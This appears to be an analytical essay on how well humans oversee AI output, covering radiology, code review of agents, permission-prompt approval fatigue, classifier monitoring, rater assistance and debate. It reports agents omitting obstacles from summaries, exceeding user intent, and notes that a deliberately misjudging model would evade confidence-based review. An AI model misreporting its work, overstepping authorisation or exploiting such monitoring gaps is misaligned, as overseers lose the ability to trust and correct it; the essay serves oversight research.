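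None of this contradicts the drop from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues found. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI fails to mark 10 of them:

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers that the AI marks | 67 | 77 |
| 10 cancers that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

The totals match the sensitivities in MASAI, and the middle row uses Taib and colleagues' percentages. The number of cancers the AI misses, 10, is invented. With AI help, readers find ten more of the cancers the AI marks and three fewer of those it misses. They find seven more cancers overall, even though the share of the AI's misses they catch falls by almost half.

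More generally, a team improves when

share marked × gain on marked errors > share unmarked × loss on unmarked errors

If an AI misses a tenth of the cancers, any gain above 3.3 points on the rest outweighs a 30-point loss on those it misses. The gain must be much larger if the AI misses most of what it should find. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. If the lack of an alert made doctors 30 points less likely to recognise sepsis, the alerts would have to make them 60 points more likely to recognise the remaining third to compensate. The evaluation measured only the model, so nobody knows whether doctors relied on it in this way.

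*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists using AI missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. They examined 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI they missed 39 that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. But they also correctly cleared 326 of the 379 healthy women, up from 255, which made 48 more correct judgements overall. The unusually high share of cancers had probably made them quick to suspect one, and the AI, which the researchers had set up for ordinary screening, pulled them back towards their normal caution. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many avoided false alarms justify one missed cancer.

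Human readers can also dismiss cancers that the AI has marked. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 45 cancers that the human second reader failed to identify after the AI had read first. The AI had marked 13 of these, and the human reader dismissed them. The AI had missed the other 32 as well. These counts don't show how many of the 32 the human reader would have found working alone.

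The overall gain in screening can be a misleading guide to oversight. A radiologist and an AI look for the same cancers, so it makes sense to count everything they find together. Someone who reviews an AI's own output has to catch that AI's errors. If the same AI also tells her where to look, she mostly faces cases like the ten cancers in the middle row of the table, where help cut the number caught from seven to four. A second AI that misses different things would make her work more like screening, because it could mark some of the first one's errors.

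## Reviewing code written by AI agents

Supervising a coding agent is hard because the agent supplies both the code and much of the evidence a programmer uses to judge it, such as a summary of the work. Experiments suggest that programmers seldom approve finished code without looking at it. More often, they run checks that could not have revealed the error. But many people do seem to stop reading short requests for permission.

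### Faulty code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic tests before they could submit it, but the researchers had told them that these tests covered only basic functionality.

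The researchers decided in advance what the agent would write. Its code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed the tests in the other two, where a comment pointed to the problem. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw their results after the first round.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Nine of 12 people fixed this. In another, the agent had to merge overlapping class times, but its code also merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 people fixed that.

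Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

| How the review went | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic extra checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

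A generic check, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code, might not expose the refund error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. It is unclear how many of these were failures of persistence. Low persistence includes settling for a quick check, and one participant told the researchers that the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. But someone may also run a generic check because she can't think of a better one. Skill clearly mattered, since self-rated beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent users of AI agents did neither better nor worse than infrequent ones, which is mildly reassuring about deskilling, although heavy users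 may differ from others in many ways.

Participants recognised 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, even though they were no more likely to make extra checks (about 91% did in both rounds). Seeing their first results may have taught them what to look for, or they may just have got used to the tasks.

The experiment can't show that AI made anyone a worse reviewer, because no participants reviewed human-written code or wrote the functions on their own. The 39% is also hard to apply to ordinary work. Two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, far more than most programmers would expect from an agent they use every day. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so programmers might miss more in ordinary work. But they also have more to lose when the code is their own, which might make them more careful.

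### Confidence, time and detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. A silent defect survived in 43 participant-task pairs, and in 34 of these (79%) the participant gave a rating of 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Confidence barely changed after participants saw their results.

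High confidence was fairly reasonable on average. If participants fixed every visible failure and left the correct code alone, about 80% of all their submitted solutions were right. But their confidence hardly differed between the correct solutions and the defective ones. An organisation that sought a second opinion only when a reviewer felt unsure would have sought one on few of these defects.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them think they had been more thorough.

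The same problem affects the most striking difference in the study. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This does not show that the extra effort led them to the defect, because finding a defect also creates work. The programmer has to understand it, change the code or ask the agent to, and test again. If that takes five minutes, the same gap would appear even if participants had searched equally long in both cases.

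People spent longer on average on the class-times task (8.7 minutes), in which only one of them succeeded, than on the refunds task (6.1 minutes), in which most did. This comparison doesn't support the idea that time alone is enough. To separate time spent finding a problem from time spent fixing it, researchers would need to record when each person first noticed something wrong. Better still, they could randomly give some people more time.

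Activity logs are also hard to interpret. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues think these pauses may reflect reading and reasoning, but participants could also have spent some of that time waiting for the agent to write a correction. Either way, a manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked would learn little about how many errors they caught.

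### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to be more careful after a visible failure. In interviews before the experiment, a user of AI tools had described how a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". Overall, the experiment did not show this effect. Within the same round, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after.

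The timing may have mattered, though. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came right after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people re-engage, and that a single success may be enough to make them relax again.

These numbers are very small. The 11 tasks came from six people, and if those six had resolved one more defect, a simple test of the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since they add up to 13 but 40% of 35 silent defects is 14. Dissanayake and colleagues report a p-value of 0.023 for the simple test, which fits 13 of 24 rather than 12, so the first rate was probably 54%.

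A temporary burst of attention doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Once it faded, people should have returned to their usual rate of 39% and resolved about 4 of the 11 defects. Most of the contrast therefore comes from an unusually bad result after the gap, and those six people may have been weaker reviewers. The usual rate is also uncertain, because everyone had already encountered a visible failure by the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right. The study would be worth repeating with a few hundred people, since a reviewer of a good agent will nearly always have just seen a success.

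### Starting from a machine's review

An older experiment tested AI help with the review itself. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review small programs in which the researchers had planted between one and seven problems. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from either a GPT-4 review or a complete review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatically generated. Each of the three conditions had 24 reviews.

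| | From scratch | With GPT-4's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who used them added almost nothing to that total. If they had kept those problems and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the reviews led developers to focus on the lines mentioned in them rather than on the rest of the code.

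The smaller number of lines supports this explanation, but another is possible. GPT-4 may have listed mostly problems people find anyway, in which case even a fully independent reviewer would have had little to add. The experiment is also too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted problem were the same with and without GPT-4's review, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to double.

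The additional problems that developers reported with GPT-4's help were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 1.6 for the extra problems GPT-4 had raised and 2.2 for the planted ones.

There is no evidence here that help made developers give up sooner. With help, they took longer on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they spent some of that time reading comments and checking them against the code. This looks more like displaced attention, as with the marks on mammograms, than lower persistence. Confidence didn't differ significantly either, so a developer who had found only half of the planted problems felt about as sure as one who had been given all of them.

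Models have improved a great deal since this experiment, and a current one would presumably list more than 42% of the problems. The complete reviews give some idea of how developers would use a fuller list. Developers kept nearly every item in them, which served them well because every item was correct. The experiment didn't test whether they would have rejected a false item.

### Wrong suggestions from people and from AI

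*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 385 participants. Each person reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which could be correct or incorrect. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. People accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically detectable effect.

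The first result is a problem for oversight because teams most need a reviewer's independent judgement on complex code. It also suggests that people accept wrong suggestions because checking a revision to complex code takes more effort and is less likely to give a clear answer, while accepting it takes one click.

The second result agrees with the earlier finding that physicians followed wrong advice about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. But it seems to conflict with a study from Saarland University. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared six pairs of students who programmed together with seven students who worked alone with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. All had 45 minutes to complete parts of a small password manager. The researchers recorded what the students said (those working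 alone thought aloud) and picked out every exchange in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge.

The human pairs averaged 35 such exchanges per session, and the students with Copilot averaged 18. The share that ended with someone accepting something on trust, without fully understanding it, was more than twice as high with Copilot. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency". He thinks people assume the AI's output is probably good enough.

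In the label experiment, people did not accept more revisions when these were labeled as AI, which suggests that they don't trust AI more just because it is AI. The human pairs may instead have questioned each other more because a partner can answer. The version of Copilot in the study mainly offered code for the student to accept, and Welter and colleagues note that asking it a question was possible but unintuitive. A current agent will explain its code at length. That could restore some of the questioning, or it could replace a student's doubts with a fluent explanation that nobody checks. With only 13 sessions, the study provides little evidence about either possibility.

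Evidence from working projects is less worrying. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. Developers adopted suggestions from AI agents significantly less often than those from human reviewers, and more than half of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt were wrong or made unnecessary by a different fix.

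These developers don't seem to be approving AI code without scrutiny. However, the longer discussions may just mean that the AI code needed more correction, and they don't show the defects that nobody raised. Open-source maintainers also have to keep working with the code they accept, unlike a student in a 45-minute session.

### Approval fatigue

Code review gives the reviewer something substantial to read, while an agent that asks permission for each command shows her only a line or two at a time, perhaps a hundred times a day. Nearly every request is harmless, and these conditions can lead to approval fatigue. In Anthropic's test on Claude Code, testers blocked only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

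Some of this inattention may be reasonable. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. A careful user would then spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command she found. Many people decide that this isn't worth it and turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

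The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that they still exercise some judgement, though not that they catch more errors in plans, because people can reject a safe plan that they merely dislike. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users can compare them with what they wanted.

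Anthropic also ran the planted commands through its classifier, a model that blocks or allows each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers approved 800 of those 937 and blocked only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures also imply that the testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. They had not seen its verdicts, so they can't have been deferring to it. Commands that a model misclassifies as harmless presumably also tend to look harmless to a tired person. If so, a person who reviews commands after an automated classifier will catch a smaller share of its misses than their average catch rate suggests.

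The comparison is probably unfair to careful users. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and they could not know as well as a real user which actions they wanted. A real user's knowledge could catch some actions that the classifier misses. In a smaller test that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A user who was still reading the prompts could have settled that question in a second. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

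### What the agent leaves out

When agents run for longer, people check the finished work rather than individual commands, and many start with the agent's own account of it. Several of the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they judged only the visible result, and interviewees associated skimming summaries, among other habits, with careless checking.

Relying on an agent's account of its work is risky if the account is incomplete. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

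For a reviewer who reads only the summary, an unmentioned obstacle is much like a silent defect. Suppose an agent has to test a program on last month's sales records, can't find the file and tests it on three invented records instead. If the agent says so in its summary, the reviewer knows at once what is missing. If it reports only that the tests passed, she has to open the tests and notice that the records aren't real. Even a reviewer who is willing to spend an hour on hard cases may check this one only briefly, because the summary gives no sign that it is hard.

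## AI assistance for people who rate AI outputs

A programmer has to work with whatever account the agent gives of its work, but a developer that pays people to rate a chatbot's answers can choose what help the raters see. This choice makes a large difference. In the most detailed study so far, by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, raters did better when an AI gathered evidence for them, but they often accepted its mistakes when it also showed its verdict. Evidence alone also stopped helping as the raters gained experience.

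### How the help works

Developers use ratings to measure how often a chatbot is wrong and to train it. They train a second model, called a reward model, on the ratings to predict how a person would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly. AI raters are cheaper than people, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that their ratings can be brittle or easy to exploit.

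Rater assistance tries to combine human and machine judgment. This is difficult because, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), people who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion tend to anchor on it, while people who work alone get no support.

The assistant that Jain and colleagues built checks one sentence at a time, in five steps:

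1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims. "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C", for example, implies that they contain the vitamin and that the amount is a useful share of what a person needs.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the source word for word.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and gives a verdict on it.
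5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

A rater can see some or all of this before giving her own verdict. The assistant can also act as a rater. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average, and took the majority verdict. Its confidence is the share of usable runs that agree with the majority. If 20 of 33 usable runs call a sentence accurate, its confidence is 61%.

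### Sending doubtful items to people

The test set contained 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. The AI rater matched that verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people in the first wave of the study, who worked without AI help, individually averaged 75.1%.

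Confidence-based routing kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to human raters. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences and the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%, so routing raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

This is a gain of about 30 sentences out of 1,918. It is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result. However, a range of other cut-offs also did better than the AI alone.

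A more serious limitation is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280. It was confident about the other 125, so nobody checked more than half of its errors. A model that misjudged sentences on purpose would presumably do so consistently, so people would never review its verdicts under this measure of confidence.

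A developer could have people check a sample of the confident verdicts too, but they would miss many of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

### What to show the rater

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. For the debate group, the assistant made one full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

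The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

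(The 71.3% for unaided raters matches the first wave's majority vote on all 280 sentences only by coincidence. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Wrong advice causes the same over-reliance in radiologists. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, but did no worse when it was wrong. This is probably because a quotation from a reliable website can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

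The over-reliance result is solid, with a p-value below 0.001. The benefit of evidence is less certain. Its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of help with none, and evidence alone did not do significantly better than evidence with reasoning and verdicts.

The best kind of help also depends on which items people receive. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If these effects were the same elsewhere, adding them would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of those routed to people. A developer who tested the assistant on ordinary sentences could therefore choose the version that does the most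 harm on the hard sentences people receive.

Explanations may cause over-reliance partly by making people less inclined to read the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Of the people who saw only the verdict and a confidence score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. But participants accepted wrong verdicts about equally often with and without explanations. Some said an explanation that conflicted with the evidence had helped them spot the AI's mistake.

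The raters in the DeepMind study don't seem to have used the AI to save effort. Every form of help increased the average time per sentence, and search results alone increased it most. Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4% without it), which suggests that extra effort helps on hard items, though the difference was barely significant. The bonus did not prevent over-reliance on verdicts, so people who follow a wrong verdict may be trying hard but believe it.

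### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought routing's overall accuracy to 91.3%. This was the study's best result, two points above routing with unaided people.

However, the unaided ratings came from the study's first wave, while the evidence-assisted ones came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task. A third wave allows a fairer comparison because it tested unaided and evidence-assisted raters at the same time. Routing reached 90.3% with the unaided raters and 90.5% with the assisted ones. At least half of the apparent benefit of evidence may therefore have come from practice.

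By the third wave, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the complete output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%. Advice that is right 60% of the time can help a novice, but it is more likely to lower the accuracy of a rater who is already right 74% of the time.

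These raters had presumably done much of their practice with AI help, since nine of the ten groups in the second wave had it. Their improvement counts against the idea that working with AI makes people steadily worse. But learning may not explain all of the improvement. Better raters may have been more likely to come back, and raters may also have slowed down. People rated 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third, though three of the four third-wave groups had AI help, which takes time to read and may explain some of the drop. If unaided raters also slowed down, they became more persistent during the study.

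The study can't show whether AI help made raters less persistent, because the researchers didn't take the help away partway through a session and compare those raters with people who had never had it. Raters could skip a sentence or answer "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers have not published how often raters did either.

Their data might still allow a rough test. Each group in the second wave had its own raters, and some of them probably rated sentences unaided in the third wave. If, among these raters, those who had AI help in the second wave skipped more sentences in the third than those who didn't, that would suggest a lasting effect. The unaided group was small, and people could have had AI help between the two waves, so only a large effect would show up. But the comparison would take almost no effort, and no other dataset follows working raters in this way.

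### Harder judgements than fact-checking

Jain later led a follow-up study with a different team. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive or biased answers. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

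Unaided people and the AI model Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 78.0%.

The team tried two kinds of help. One showed three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without the AI's confidence. The other divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. But on items the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. When the AI's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one, doing so only 11% of the time on items about deception.

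This looks like the same over-reliance, though the evidence is weaker than in the DeepMind study because the team did not randomly assign who got help. The reference answers are also imperfect. The team required only at least 90% of them to be right in each dataset, and Sonnet's answers differed from them on about 35% of items. In the worst case, more than a quarter of Sonnet's apparent mistakes would be errors in the reference answers, and a rater who followed the AI on those items would be right.

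Routing did not help either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human or assisted ratings. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

The likely reason is that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. When one of Sonnet's right answers was paired with one of its wrong ones, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The DeepMind rater, by contrast, was trained for its one task, and its confidence came from up to 50 runs per sentence. Confidence-based routing therefore seems to need an AI whose confidence reliably predicts its mistakes, and developers may not have one for judgements about deception or unsafe plans.

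### Critiques and debates

A critique points out possible faults and leaves the rater to decide whether they are real. OpenAI tested this approach in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. Jain and colleagues summarise the result as promising but limited, since CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more real faults also tends to report more false ones.

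Debate gives the judge a case for each side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Early results with human judges were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, longer debates helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. The DeepMind debaters had no text that was hidden from the raters. Their debates did not help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. The raters may have ignored the debates, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

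Two later experiments were more favourable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

That comparison puts the adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. People ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would beat debate on average. Many real systems would be right more often than that. The strongest reason to use debate is therefore to protect against an adviser that is wrong or dishonest, since people's 70% accuracy with debate is much better than 37%.

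In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that a model was usually right, and chose questions so that it was right on three out of four. After talking to it, people scored 71%, below the model's own 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall, because seeing both sides made them more sceptical in general, including of correct answers.

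*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 507 people judged claims about little-known technologies. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. In the main condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, while a single adviser produced no improvement.

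The rise is smaller than it sounds, because people who simply guessed again between the two options would also have climbed from 41% to about 50%. The main condition had only about 92 people, and its final score is statistically compatible with guessing. Two other groups also read a debate about the claim they were judging, before discussing it with others. Pooled across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better than chance but leaves many wrong verdicts. Style also sways judges. When Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added devices such as jargon and extra length to one side of a debate, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

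One condition in the experiment by Carro and colleagues comes close to testing people after help has ended. Participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim that the debate had not covered. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original claim before they read anything. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the debate left them worse at judging the new claim. Because they answered only a single question with two options, the result is little evidence of whether they would have kept working on a hard one.

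## What lower persistence would do to oversight designs

No published study appears to have measured whether people give up sooner on review work after AI help. Liu and colleagues tested fraction problems and reading questions, while most studies of reviewers and raters measured people's accuracy while they had help. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Christoph Trattner proposes abandonment and "willingness to continue after difficulty" as measures for fact-checking experiments, but he reports only accuracy results from his own experiment. The claim that AI help makes reviewers less persistent is therefore an inference. If it is right, the damage depends heavily on what a system does with the items reviewers abandon.

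### How review differs from the experiments

The people who rate chatbot answers are the closest match to the people in the persistence experiments. Jain and colleagues recruited their raters through Prolific, as Liu and colleagues did. But Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, so a rater gained no time or money by skipping a sentence. They also asked raters to avoid skipping and to put quality before quantity. The hourly pay and the instructions should both make people more persistent than a flat fee does. A programmer who approves an agent's commands has an incentive to hurry, because she wants to get back to her own work and nobody pays her to approve carefully.

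Professionals also usually have more at stake, which should narrow any gap in persistence, as pay for correct answers may have done in the logic-puzzle experiment. But much oversight work has low stakes for the person doing it. For example, a rater judges one sentence among thousands and may never learn whether she was right.

The problem could be worse in oversight work because reviewers look for errors instead of producing answers. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem knows she has no answer and has to press "skip", but a reviewer who gives up can approve the item. Stopping early then feels like finishing, so giving up is probably easier. An organisation can't count how often this happens because the log shows a completed review.

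The most obvious difference is that reviewers usually keep their AI help, which may or may not make unaided persistence irrelevant (discussed below).

### Fact-checking after the help has ended

Two experiments tested people on tasks similar to review after taking away their AI help, though neither measured persistence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, followed 67 participants through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

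Nearly all of this decline was on fake items. Accuracy on them fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Early stopping would produce this pattern, because someone who stops before noticing anything wrong will call the item real, but so would a growing tendency to trust the news for any other reason. The study had no group without AI, and the researchers divided their 49 items among the sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, also fell by 6.8 points over the month, though this could easily be chance.

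Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested people ten days after they had used an AI fact-checking tool. On five new claims, people who had seen the tool's verdicts scored 60.8%, and people who had explored its evidence step by step scored 58.7%. A randomly assigned control group that had only read unrelated news scored 61.4%. The researchers found no sign of lasting harm, although a drop of 8 to 10 points is within the uncertainty. A fourth group, which had checked claims without the tool, scored 77.1%. But the researchers recruited that group later, and only 46% of its members returned for the test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Those who returned may have been unusually willing to do tedious work.

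Both results would fit an effect that is strongest just after help ends and fades within days. The fading would do little to help a reviewer who uses AI all day, since her last session would always have ended only minutes earlier.

People also abandon this kind of work without any influence from AI. When Churina and colleagues interviewed eight people while developing their tool, many gave up on checking a claim within five minutes, before they had seen the tool.

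### A calculation with the routing figures

Jain and colleagues' results give a sense of how much accuracy a system could lose if raters became less persistent. Confidence-based routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% because the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280 routed sentences and the AI on only 60.5%. Any estimate of the loss based on these figures is hypothetical, since nobody knows how many of these sentences raters would abandon after a session of AI help.

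In Experiment 1 by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI attempted 80% of the unaided problems, compared with 89% in the control group. Suppose that completed checks fell in the same proportion, 0.80/0.89, or by about 10%. The raters would then get about 179 of the 280 sentences right instead of 200. The AI gets 1,513 of the other sentences right, so if abandoned sentences count as wrong, overall accuracy is

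(1,513 + 179) / 1,918 = 88.2%

If raters completed 15% fewer checks, routing would no longer improve accuracy, because the raters would be right no more often than the AI. But a developer could use the AI's verdict on the checks that raters abandon. If those verdicts are right 60.5% of the time, overall accuracy would be 89.1% after a 10% fall in completed checks.

| Fall in completed checks | Abandoned sentences count as wrong | AI's verdict used on abandoned sentences |
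|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| 3% (as in Experiment 2) | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| 7% (as in the reading experiment) | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| 10% (as in Experiment 1) | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| 15% | 87.7% | 89.0% |

The 3% row deserves more weight than the 10% row because it comes from Experiment 2, which was better controlled. Even in that experiment, the true fall could be zero.

The table probably exaggerates the loss, because it counts the majority vote as one person's verdict. Five or six people rated each sentence, so if one gave up, the others could still settle it. A developer that saved money by using one rater per sentence would lose this protection. In the study's second wave, individual unaided raters were right on 67.3% of the routed sentences, which would give an overall accuracy of 88.7%. A 10% fall in completed checks would then lower it to 87.7%, the same as the AI alone.

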